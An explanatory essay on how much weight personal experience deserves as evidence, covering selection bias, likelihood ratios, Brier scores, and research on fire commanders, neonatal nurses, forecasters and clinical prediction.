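# How much weight personal experience deserves as evidence

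## What personal experience is evidence of, and how its weight can be measured

Personal experience is what someone has observed, done or undergone and offers in support of a claim. It can be one afternoon as a hospital patient or thirty years of running a ward. People rely on it constantly because nobody has collected better evidence on most everyday questions. In disputes, it is usually set against systematic evidence, such as a randomised trial or a census. Systematic evidence consists of observations gathered according to a plan, which sets out in advance which cases count, what to compare them with and how to measure the outcomes.

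Psychologists disagreed for decades about how far to trust experienced people. Some mostly studied experts' successes, while others mostly studied their errors. Kahneman and Klein, prominent members of opposing camps, examined the dispute together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and reported that they agreed most of the time. They argued that a practised intuition deserves trust where the environment is predictable and the person has had a proper chance to learn its regularities. Years of service alone are therefore weak grounds for trust. A listener also needs to know what the person encountered in those years and which claim the experience is meant to support.

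### What an appeal to experience asserts

An empirical claim is about what is, was or will be the case, for example that a drug lowers the death rate. An evaluative claim is about what is good, bad, right, wrong or worth having, for example that two extra months of life are worth the nausea. Personal experience can bear on both kinds. Someone who has had the nausea knows something about what it is like, though that knowledge has limits. The weight of experience is easier to measure for empirical claims, because an observer can check whether they turned out to be true.

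When a physiotherapist says, "I have treated bad backs this way for twenty years, and it works," the statement combines a report of events with claims about frequency and cause. The report is that these patients came, had the treatment and later said they felt better. To accept it, a listener need only believe that the physiotherapist is honest and remembers correctly. The claim about frequency is that people with bad backs generally feel better after the treatment. The clinic's patients support this only if they resemble the people who never came, or who came once and did not return. The claim about cause is that the treatment made them better. Judging that requires some idea of how the same people would have fared without it, which even a thousand patients cannot provide if all of them were treated.

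Quarrels about experience often start when the listener doubts the speaker's claim about the cause, and the speaker takes this as a denial of the events or an accusation of lying. A listener can believe the physiotherapist's account of every event in her career and still not know whether the treatment has any effect.

A single experience can be useful evidence, because one good observation is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. If a railway company insists that the 7.15 has never left late, a passenger who was sitting in it at the platform at 7.40 can refute that. Claims about how often something happens, or why, are much harder to settle from one person's experience.

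### How honest experience misleads

Personal experience is a selective sample of cases. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that doctors often see a biased subset of their patients, the ones who come back, and that managers follow the careers of the people they hire but rarely of those they turn down. Similarly, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how judges deciding on bail can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release that defendant.

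Suppose a manager interviews a hundred applicants, hires twenty and sees sixteen of them do well. This 80% success rate is evidence of good judgement only if the rejected applicants would have done worse. If sixty-four of those eighty would also have done well, the interviews did not improve the selection, but the manager never sees how they would have performed. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) summarises a formal model of this situation that the two published in 1978. The model combined the accuracy of a person's judgement with the share of candidates accepted, the share who would succeed anyway and the effect of being accepted. Under a wide range of conditions in the model, people with poor judgement saw enough good results to become and remain confident in it.

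Even people who see the outcomes usually have nothing to compare them with. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials, with 2,900 patients, that had randomly assigned people to a real treatment, a placebo or no treatment. The untreated patients improved too. The improvement was 0.24 standard deviations without treatment, 0.44 with a placebo and 1.01 with the real treatment, in a unit that lets researchers combine different symptom scales. A clinician who credited the treatment with the whole change would have overstated its effect beyond placebo by a factor of nearly two. Most of these treatments were not drugs, and the complaints were conditions such as pain, nausea, insomnia and depression, so the proportions would not apply to antibiotics, for example. Patients who knew they were getting no treatment may also have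 rated their progress lower.

Some of that improvement comes from timing. *Effectiveness of manual therapies* (2010), a British evidence review, points out that patients tend to visit a clinic when their symptoms are unusually bad. Extreme symptoms usually drift back towards their ordinary level, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This would happen even if the clinician gave no treatment.

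Memory is also selective. Someone who misses a job interview because of a late train remembers that train for years but forgets the forty punctual ones from the same winter. Einhorn and Hogarth observe that people tend to remember how often something happened, but a probability also requires counting the times it did not happen. To find out whether the train is late more often in the rain, a commuter would need to count late and punctual trains on both wet and dry days, but most people count only the late trains on wet days. Confirmation bias, which Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor what one already believes, makes this selection worse. Hartman (2009), in *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?*, adds that quirks of perception and memory can make symptoms seem improved when they have not changed.

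People can also bring about the result they predict. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and who serves those customers best. Suppose that every customer leaves 15% after good service and 8% after poor service, and that the waiter's hunches are just guesses. Each evening the people he picked leave 15% and the others leave 8%, so his predictions always come true even though he can't tell who will tip well. He could test his hunches by giving poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. But if his hunches are sound, the experiment costs him money, and a waiter who is already earning good tips has little reason to run it.

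Real servers have this habit too. *Restaurant service linked to customer demographics, race, research finds* (2013) reports that the sociologist Zachary Brewster surveyed 200 servers in 18 restaurants in the south-eastern United States and found that they were more likely to give better service to the types of customer they believed to be good tippers. The survey establishes the first half of the loop, in which servers' expectations affect their service, but it cannot establish how much of the difference in tips the service then caused.

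*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) opens with a New York physician who, early in the twentieth century, became known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could see it. He felt patients' tongues with his fingers, and his diagnoses were always right because his unwashed hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. The paper calls an environment "wicked" when feedback on whether past judgements were right is missing, poor or misleading, and "kind" when that feedback is plentiful and accurate. It adds that where the distortion is systematic, a larger sample might not help. Another ten years of practice would only have made the physician more confident.

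A bad experience can also prevent the later experience that could correct it. If a manager drops a new process after a bad first week, nobody in that office will find out how it would have performed by the sixth month. A manager who had a lucky first week would keep using the process and could discover its drawbacks, so mistaken dislikes tend to last longer than mistaken enthusiasms.

People also don't interpret the outcomes they do see neutrally. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, a 2025 experiment, gave supervisors of trainee family doctors written cases in which the diagnostic reasoning was identical and only the ending differed. When the diagnosis turned out wrong, they scored the reasoning one point lower on a ten-point scale. Someone who learns from results in this way will sometimes abandon a sound habit because of bad luck, or keep a poor one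 because it happened to work.

A listener can in principle correct for selection, but only by knowing how it works. Suppose a website shows 80 favourable reviews of a hotel and 20 unfavourable ones, and that 40% of satisfied guests write a review but only 10% of dissatisfied guests do. Dividing each count by its rate gives 200 satisfied guests and 200 dissatisfied ones, so the hotel pleases half its guests, not four fifths. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) proves that ideal reasoners who see a skewed sample of earlier people's decisions can still learn the truth by making this kind of correction if they know the rates, but that learning can fail if they are wrong about the rates by an arbitrarily small amount. These theorems concern decisions, not stories, and they do not show that every small error prevents learning. Still, someone who hears an anecdote at dinner has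 almost no idea how many people with less interesting stories did not tell them.

### Why sincere people report opposite experiences

Two honest people in the same town and the same job often report quite different things, which they would not do if experience were a fair sample of the world. In *Different Worlds*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017) begins with a puzzle from his training. He and a colleague studied under the same teachers, practised the same kinds of therapy and saw the same types of patient. Her patients regularly had dramatic emotional breakdowns in the consulting room, while his calmly analysed their problems, however much he hoped for a breakdown. A supervisor who reviewed one of his sessions remarked that he seemed uncomfortable with strong emotion. Alexander had thought he was hiding this, and concluded that his patients had been picking up on his discomfort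 and staying calm to oblige him.

One possible reason people have opposite experiences is that they unknowingly draw different behaviour out of those they meet. The waiter's loop works the same way, except that the waiter knows he is serving some tables better than others.

Alexander argues that people's acquaintances are unrepresentative of the population, whether or not they chose them that way. He cites a figure of 46% for the share of Americans who are young-earth creationists, but guesses that there are none among his hundred closest friends, colleagues and acquaintances. If those hundred were drawn at random from the population, the chance of finding no creationists would be 0.54^100, or about two in a thousand trillion trillion. His experience is therefore almost no evidence about the country, though it is excellent evidence about his own circle. People also interpret ambiguous events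 differently. When a boss calls a piece of work "okay", one employee may hear approval and another a put-down. Alexander places everyone on a scale from clinical paranoia to Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition that leaves people almost unable to distrust anyone. He suggests that people at different points on the scale notice different things before they begin to reason about them.

He uses these mechanisms to make sense of letters from women in the technology industry, some of whom described constant mistreatment while others had met none in decades. He thinks luck with employers is too weak to explain such extreme records. His essay is itself an argument from personal experience, and he does not measure how much each mechanism contributes. The essay does show that two contradictory reports can both be honest, so a listener who hears only one should keep in mind that the other may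 exist.

### The likelihood ratio

Saying that experience is "some evidence" does not get a listener very far, and probability theory allows something more exact. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it:

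odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% belief has odds of 1 and an 80% belief has odds of 4. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves those odds unchanged, however vivid it is.

Suppose a listener thinks a treatment is equally likely to work or not, and a practitioner who has used it for twenty years sincerely says that it works. If it does work, the practitioner would say so with probability 0.95. If it does not, the practitioner would still say so with probability 0.80, because some patients recover on their own and come back grateful, and others never return. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so the listener's odds that the treatment works rise from 1 to 1.19, which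 raises the probability from 50% to about 54%.

Suppose now that a trial reports a benefit, and that trials of this design do so with probability 0.80 when a treatment works and 0.05 when it does not. The ratio is 16, and belief rises to about 94%. The practitioner was more likely than the trial to recognise a treatment that works (0.95 against 0.80). The trial's report is stronger evidence only because the trial is much less likely to report a benefit when the treatment is useless. For the same reason, a study is not strong evidence just because it is a trial. A careless trial that finds a benefit in 30% of useless treatments has a ratio of 2.7 and raises belief only to 73%.

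If the practitioner says that the treatment does *not* work, the probability of hearing this is 0.05 if it works and 0.20 if it does not. That is a ratio of one quarter, which lowers belief from 50% to 20%. Because practitioners so seldom reject a treatment, this is fairly strong evidence, whereas praise from the same person, based on the same twenty years, is weak evidence.

By contrast, a report of a plain event can be strong evidence. Suppose a neighbour says that the lift was out of order yesterday. Neighbours nearly always say this when it is true and hardly ever when it is false. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01, the likelihood ratio is 95, and the remark raises a listener's confidence from 50% to about 99%. The ratio is high because neighbours rarely make this remark when the lift is working, not because they have any expertise.

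The practitioner knows more than the listener does, including the individual cases, the failures left out of the summary, and whether the summary is sincere. The practitioner can therefore be close to certain about what happened in the clinic, while the listener has to allow for exaggeration. But they are in nearly the same position when judging whether the treatment caused the recoveries, because neither has seen the patients who went without it. The experience should therefore change the practitioner's beliefs about what happened much more than the listener's, but their beliefs about what caused it hardly any more.

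### When many reports agree

One practitioner moved the listener by four points, and asking more of them could move the listener further. If ten practitioners independently conclude that the treatment works, their ratios multiply to 1.19 (more exactly 1.1875) to the tenth power, or about 5.6, and belief rises to about 85%. Around sixteen such practitioners would provide as much evidence as the trial.

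But the calculation holds only if the opinions are independent, meaning that once we know whether the treatment works, one practitioner's opinion gives no further hint about another's. Opinions are not independent when practitioners attended the same school, read the same newsletter and treat a complaint that gets better anyway. In the extreme case, where whatever persuades one of them persuades them all, ten endorsements are no stronger evidence than one, and belief stays at 54%.

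The evidence can be weaker still. Suppose that, whether or not the treatment works, there is a 0.75 probability that the complaint is of a kind that clears up by itself. If it is, every practitioner sees recoveries and endorses the treatment. If the complaint lingers, each practitioner endorses the treatment with probability 0.80 if it works and 0.20 if it does not. One practitioner's endorsement is as informative as before, because its overall probability is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.95 if the treatment works and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80 if it does not. But ten endorsements out of ten now have probability 0.777 if the treatment works and 0.750 if it does not, a ratio of 1.04. They move the listener only from 50% to 51%, which is less than a single endorsement would.

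If the complaint clears up by itself, every practitioner can be expected to endorse the treatment, and none of their endorsements means anything. Had eight practitioners said yes and two said no, the listener could have ruled out that possibility, and the split would have had a ratio above 4,000. Real biases are seldom so complete. Still, the untreated patients in the trials that Krogsbøll and colleagues pooled improved on average, and every practitioner who treats such complaints will see that improvement and be tempted to take credit for it. A profession's unanimous agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless its members would have noticed if the treatment had failed.

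### Scoring a track record

The probabilities in these examples were made up. Estimating real ones requires knowing how often a person endorses a claim when it is true and how often when it is false. This takes a track record, which is a scored list of the person's past judgements, including the wrong ones.

A person's confidence is a poor measure of how much weight their experience deserves. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure after each interview that he could foresee how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the forecasts were almost worthless, but Kahneman and Klein recount that he remained just as sure about each new candidate. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports a more recent test, using 384 expert ratings that could be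 marked right or wrong. On a scale of one to five, the experts' average confidence was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Familiarity with the subject did not predict correctness either. Across 2,530 ratings by junior raters, confidence did rise with accuracy, but the correlation was only about 0.1, too weak to be much use in deciding whom to believe.

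People who state probabilities can be scored exactly. Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the things they give a 70% probability should happen. Calibration is valuable but not sufficient. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says "70%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Forecasters also need discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

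The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. If someone makes ten forecasts of 70% and seven come true, those seven contribute (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 each and the other three contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each. The total is 2.1, so the score, which is the average, is 0.21. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

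Suppose a better forecaster predicts rain in the rainy town for twenty days, fourteen of them wet. On ten mornings the forecast is 90%, and it rains on nine of those days. On the other ten the forecast is 50%, and it rains on five. The forecaster scores 0.09 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.17. The colleague who said 70% every morning scores 0.21 over the same days. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the better forecaster's whole advantage comes from discrimination between outcomes.

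This scale penalizes overconfidence heavily. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Over ten such forecasts, seven hits at 0.01 each and three misses at 0.81 each total 2.5, for an average score of 0.25. These people are right far more often than a coin flip would be, but overstating their confidence gives them the same score as someone who says 50% to everything.

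A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, a forecaster who says "1%" every day will score about 0.01 without knowing anything else about the weather. The fair test compares the experienced person's score with the score a simple rule, such as always stating the long-run frequency, would get on the same questions.

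## Fire commanders, nurses and weather forecasters

Scores of this kind are hard to get in some of the jobs where people most readily trust experience. A fire commander does not announce a 70% chance that a roof will hold, and fires differ too much to compare commanders' results easily. The best-known research on such jobs therefore examined how experienced people reach their judgements, and mostly did not establish how often those judgements are right.

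### How fire commanders decide

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues set out to learn how people make life-and-death decisions in seconds. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports their interviews with 26 American fire commanders, who averaged 23 years of firefighting experience. Each commander described a difficult fire or rescue from beginning to end. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked, for every point where the commander could have acted differently, what the commander had noticed and which other actions had come to mind. The 32 incidents contained 156 of these decision points.

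At 127 of the 156 points, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that went with it. Commanders compared options at only 18 points and had to invent a response at the other 11. The researchers had expected them to compare just two options, because commanders have no time to weigh many. Commanders seldom felt that they had made a decision.

Klein and colleagues called their account of this the recognition-primed decision model, and one of the rescues shows how it works. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down, barely conscious, across the metal supports of a road sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. In the model's first step, the commander recognized what kind of problem this was, which brought to mind a goal (secure her before moving her) and a standard tool, a harness that snaps on from the front.

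Next, the commander tests the option by imagining it. This one pictured his crew turning the woman over to fasten the harness, and saw that they might drop her or fall themselves. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He rejected the harness and considered the next standard tool, a strap, but it had the same fault. Then he thought of the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It fastens from behind with a single buckle, so he ordered it. Less than a minute had passed since his arrival. He had considered several options one after another, without comparing them. If an option had been nearly right, he would have adjusted it instead of dropping it.

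The belt turned out to be a poor choice. Ladder belts are sized to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through hers. She survived because a second crew had raised a ladder below and caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists, which had not occurred to him because firefighters no longer think of rope as a rescue tool. Recognition let him find something to try within seconds, but he never considered the best option available.

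A commander who recognizes a type of fire also expects it to behave in certain ways, and can notice when it doesn't. Another officer led his men into a burning house and aimed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought it more likely that he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which didn't fit the pattern he was used to.

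In one incident, an oil tank at a pumping station ruptured and ignited in midwinter. The local fire companies came from six small towns, and their chiefs had plenty of experience, but none with a fire like this. They argued over what to do and compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. The fire burned for a week. The crews got it under control largely because they brought in consultants who had handled fires of that size and saw at once what was needed.

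This is good evidence about how commanders think, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since a commander who misreads a fire will also act on the first option that comes to mind. Klein and colleagues say they were studying the process of deciding, not its correctness. They had no group of novices for comparison, relied on the commanders' memories, and sometimes had to suggest the alternative action that made a moment count as a decision point. They presented the model as a hypothesis.

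Commanders also hold some beliefs that are hard to test by fighting fires. One commander criticised colleagues who break the back windows of a burning house and spray water in from outside, which he said drives the fire further into the building. He may have been right, but a commander who always attacks from inside never sees how well spraying from outside would have worked.

Chess players, unlike firefighters, have ratings based on wins and losses. Larrick and Feiler describe studies in which masters thought aloud over a position. They quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves and worse ones. Masters could also reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look, but their advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. So fast recognition can be real skill, at least in chess, where the same patterns recur and every game has a result.

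### What the nurses knew

In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could pick out babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. According to Kahneman and Klein, who summarise the study, the nurses could not at first explain how they did it. This is tacit knowledge, which a person uses without being able to put it fully into words. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter stopped asking for general explanations and instead asked what the nurses had seen in particular babies, and when. The answers produced a list of cues. Some were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the list became the basis of a training programme for new nurses.

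A companion study shows what such a list looks like. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses about necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease of small newborns that kills 20–40% of those who get it. Textbooks of the time tended to list its signs without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses' accounts sorted them into three groups:

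| Group | Examples | What an experienced nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs in the gut | swelling belly, traces of blood in the stool, vomiting | with one or two of these, begins to suspect the disease and watches for more |
| Signs of infection | change of colour or activity, more pauses in breathing, unstable temperature | if these accompany two or more early gut signs, usually alerts a doctor or the nurse in charge, who may stop feeds |
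| Late signs in the gut | discoloured or hard belly, no bowel sounds, visible blood in the stool | calls a doctor immediately |

Almost every early sign also appears in babies who do not have the disease. The nurses' skill was in checking each sign against the baby's chart and knowing which signs would follow if the baby had it.

Militello expected the 14 most experienced nurses, who had worked in neonatal intensive care for ten years on average, to think differently from the five with one to three years there. She found few differences and suggested that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the strategies. The comparison is too small to settle this, and it covered how nurses described their methods, not how often they were right. If she is correct, a listener has little more reason to trust this judgement from a nurse with fifteen years on the ward than from one with three.

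Neither nurse study, as described by its researchers or in summaries, provides the numbers needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Militello asked for mistaken hunches and missed cases as well as successes, which most collectors of expert stories don't do, but memorable cases chosen by nurses can't give an error rate. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 babies on a ward develop an infection, and that two nurses each spot 45 of them before the blood test does. The first nurse also suspects 95 of the 950 uninfected babies, and the second suspects 475. Both can tell an interviewer about the same 45 successes. But the first nurse's suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10, or 9, and raises the probability of infection from 5% to 32%. The second nurse's suspicion has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.50, or 1.8, and raises the probability only to 9%.

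How researchers choose experts does not fill this gap. Nurse managers nominated Militello's experienced group, and Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that such research usually relies on peers' opinions. They defend the practice where colleagues have seen results, as when firefighters agree that a fire would have spread less under a different captain. Larrick and Feiler are warier because an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently without any of the predictions coming true. They count someone as an expert only if that person's superior performance can be reproduced.

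Making tacit knowledge explicit has limits too. Larrick and Feiler report a 2004 experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the signs in them, or from a list followed by the photograph. Junior doctors did better when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse, even though every sign on the list was accurate, perhaps because it drew their attention to signs they would rightly have ignored. A list taken from experts can therefore help beginners without containing everything the experts know. In *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016) used the same kind of interview with 14 doctors, from interns to senior faculty. They turned the results into simulated patients with sepsis, so that trainees could practise noticing the cues as well as read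 about them.

### Forecasts of rain and of pneumonia

Weather forecasters' judgements are easier to score than those of other experienced professionals, because forecasters publish probabilities and the outcome is soon known. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American forecasts of rain and of daily high and low temperatures, and concluded that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. Larrick and Feiler cite that paper for the finding that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. As the previous section noted, most people who are 90% confident are right about 70% of the time.

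A listener can accept the probabilities given by a forecaster with this record, and the forecasts are strong evidence. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, the odds of rain are 0.43 before the forecast and 9 after a calibrated forecast of 90%. That gives the forecast a likelihood ratio of 21, higher than the 16 for the well-run trial in the earlier example. A forecaster who says "90%" in that town and is right nine times in ten must also be able to tell wet days from dry ones.

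Forecasters owe part of this record to their tools, which include pressure readings, reports from distant stations, historical patterns and computer models. The figure doesn't measure how reliable a farmer's feeling for the weather is after forty years outdoors. Practice in stating probabilities, a narrower kind of experience than years of watching the weather, may matter as well. According to the abstract of a 1981 research review, reproduced in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), weather forecasters are quite well calibrated and typically have several years of experience in assessing probabilities.

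Doctors judging pneumonia are a useful contrast, because they too see many cases and can check their judgments against an X-ray. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead followed physicians as they treated patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic (*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, 2009, a reprint of a 1981 study). Experience had taught the physicians which signs matter, but they still overestimated the probability of pneumonia. They responded sensibly to differences in how informative the symptoms were, and appeared to make correct use of how common the disease was.

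In a more recent survey, described in *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, practitioners read descriptions of patients and estimated the chance of disease. For a patient with a positive chest X-ray, senior physicians put the probability of pneumonia at 95%, where the scientific literature supports 46–65%. For a negative X-ray they said 50%, against 10–19%. If 55% of patients with positive X-rays really have pneumonia, a physician who says 95% for all of them gets a Brier score of 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Experience helped somewhat, since the senior physicians came closer to the published figures than residents and nurse practitioners did. These were written cases, however, and doctors may judge differently with a patient in the room.

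Doctors do not always overdiagnose pneumonia. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: X-ray enables docs to more accurately diagnose pneumonia* describes research on 2,810 European patients with a cough. Their doctors judged whether each patient had pneumonia, and an X-ray then checked the answer. The doctors wrongly diagnosed it in only 31 patients, about 1%, but had more trouble identifying the patients who did have it. These doctors only had to answer yes or no, and someone who puts the risk at 30% when it is 5% will still answer no. A doctor can therefore make a sound decision from a badly wrong estimate of the risk, and a patient should ask whether the doctor's experience has trained the decision or the estimate.

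The professions may differ partly because their members learn different things from a mistake. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain too often will see within weeks that too many of those days stay dry. A doctor who overestimates the chance of pneumonia and treats it sees most patients get better, which fits the belief that they had it. Doctors also have good reason to worry more about missing a case of pneumonia than about ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and that worry may raise the probability they state.

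### The two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein base their account on a definition by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation calls up information stored in memory, which supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing the same kind of thing as someone who can tell from a friend's voice on the phone that the friend is tired. If intuition works this way, it can be accurate only when there is something to recognise and the person has had a chance to learn it.

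The first condition is therefore a high-validity environment, one in which observable cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. Such an environment can still involve a lot of luck, as in poker, where a good player can learn which bets are favourable. Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that buildings show early signs of collapse and babies show early signs of infection. They doubt that any public information can predict the price of a particular share, since traders would already have acted on it, and they are similarly doubtful about long-range political forecasts.

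The second condition is enough opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. How much practice is needed depends on the task. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, while a chess master needs about 10,000 hours. Skill can develop where these conditions hold, but talent matters too, so a particular veteran may still lack the skill.

A strong feeling of being right is no substitute for these conditions. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT got this wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities. The wrong answer comes to mind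 as quickly as a right one would and feels no different. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, so a manager who reads three glowing references may feel sure of a candidate even if all three referees are repeating the same story.

Someone can also meet both conditions in one part of a job but not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule among professionals. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a firm and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. A financial analyst may judge correctly that a company will prosper but have no skill in telling whether its shares are cheap. Confidence earned on the questions professionals answer well can carry over to those they answer badly, where feedback comes late or not at all. Klein's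 impression is that forecasters and engineers are less prone to this because they get clear feedback and suffer for their errors, and that they typically decline questions outside their field. An expert who sometimes declines to answer may therefore deserve more trust on the questions he or she does answer.

The typhoid doctor of the previous section spread the disease with his unwashed hands. He had a reliable cue, since the patients he picked out did fall ill, and his feedback was quick and clear. His track record would have looked superb, with a Brier score close to zero. His predictions that patients would develop typhoid deserved belief, but he was wrong about why they came true, and no list of predictions and outcomes could have revealed his mistake. Someone would have had to leave some of the patients he suspected unexamined and see whether they stayed well. The two conditions are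 therefore safest to rely on where experts cannot bring about the result they predict, as in weather forecasting.

It is less clear how accurately the conditions predict who will perform well. Kahneman and Klein drew on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed professions in which experienced people did well, among them livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and others in which they did poorly, such as stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists. Shanteau then compared the lists and found that predictability and good feedback were among the differences. The conditions fit these professions partly because researchers derived the conditions from them. In a stronger test, one team would rate the predictability and feedback of many tasks before another team scored how well people do them.

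Larrick and Feiler describe a 2013 experiment that supports the condition about feedback. Participants had to learn the demand for a product from past sales. When stock was left over, they saw exactly how much customers had wanted. When everything sold, they learned only that demand had exceeded the stock. They came to underestimate average demand, even if they had training in supply chains and were paid for accuracy. Demand followed a pattern that they could have learned, so their error came from the feedback. But this was one experimental task, and it does not show that feedback explains the differences between whole professions.

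### Where Kahneman and Klein still differed

Kahneman and Klein's agreement on the conditions left room to disagree about the many decisions that only partly meet them. Both thought most intuitive judgements turn out well, but they had different hunches about how often such judgements fail. When an organisation resisted replacing judgement with a formula or another formal method, Kahneman usually saw the resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the method.

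In a later joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, a business magazine, Klein said that nobody should act on a gut feeling without examining it, but it is an important piece of data. He thought mergers and new markets are regular enough for executives' intuitions about them to be worth hearing. Kahneman was less willing to trust intuition about unique or nearly unique problems, because experts do not know exactly where their expertise ends. He would trust a surgeon who has done the same operation many times.

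They disagreed about checklists for a related reason. Klein wants pilots to use them before take-off, but he argued that in a confused situation the hard part is judging whether a rule applies, which a checklist cannot do. Kahneman replied that people need checklists most in uncertain situations, because a list can restrain overconfidence even if it does not prevent every error. The example of the commander on the overpass could support either view. No checklist would have told him that the woman's position ruled out the standard harness, but one that included "rope" might have prevented her fall.

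They also differed on when to use intuition. Kahneman advised waiting until the facts have been collected. He warned that a buyer who names a price for a company too early will give that number too much weight. Klein worried that techniques for avoiding error can also suppress insight, and said that people need a quick first judgement to know which facts are worth collecting. Neither cited a study in the interview that compared the two approaches.

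## Clinical psychologists compared with simple formulas

Kahneman and Klein's disagreement over formulas stems from clinical psychology, where researchers have compared experienced judgement with simple arithmetic since the 1920s. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists often have to predict what one person will do, such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. They read the file, talk to the person and form an overall impression. Many of them believe that an experienced clinician's impression captures how the facts fit together in a particular person, and that no formula can do this. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl set out how to test this empirical claim.

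### Meehl's test

Researchers have a clinician and a formula make predictions about the same people, then count whose predictions come true more often. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes the two most important rules for this comparison. Both predictions must rest on exactly the same facts, and researchers must not judge the formula by how well it fits the people they used to derive it. If all three red-haired patients in a small sample happen to relapse, a formula fitted to that sample may treat red hair as a warning sign, and it will do badly with next year's patients.

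Some early formulas were very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess reported on 3,000 offenders on parole from three Illinois prisons. For each offender he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every offender.

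In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with a formula that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and school marks. The counsellors also had other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

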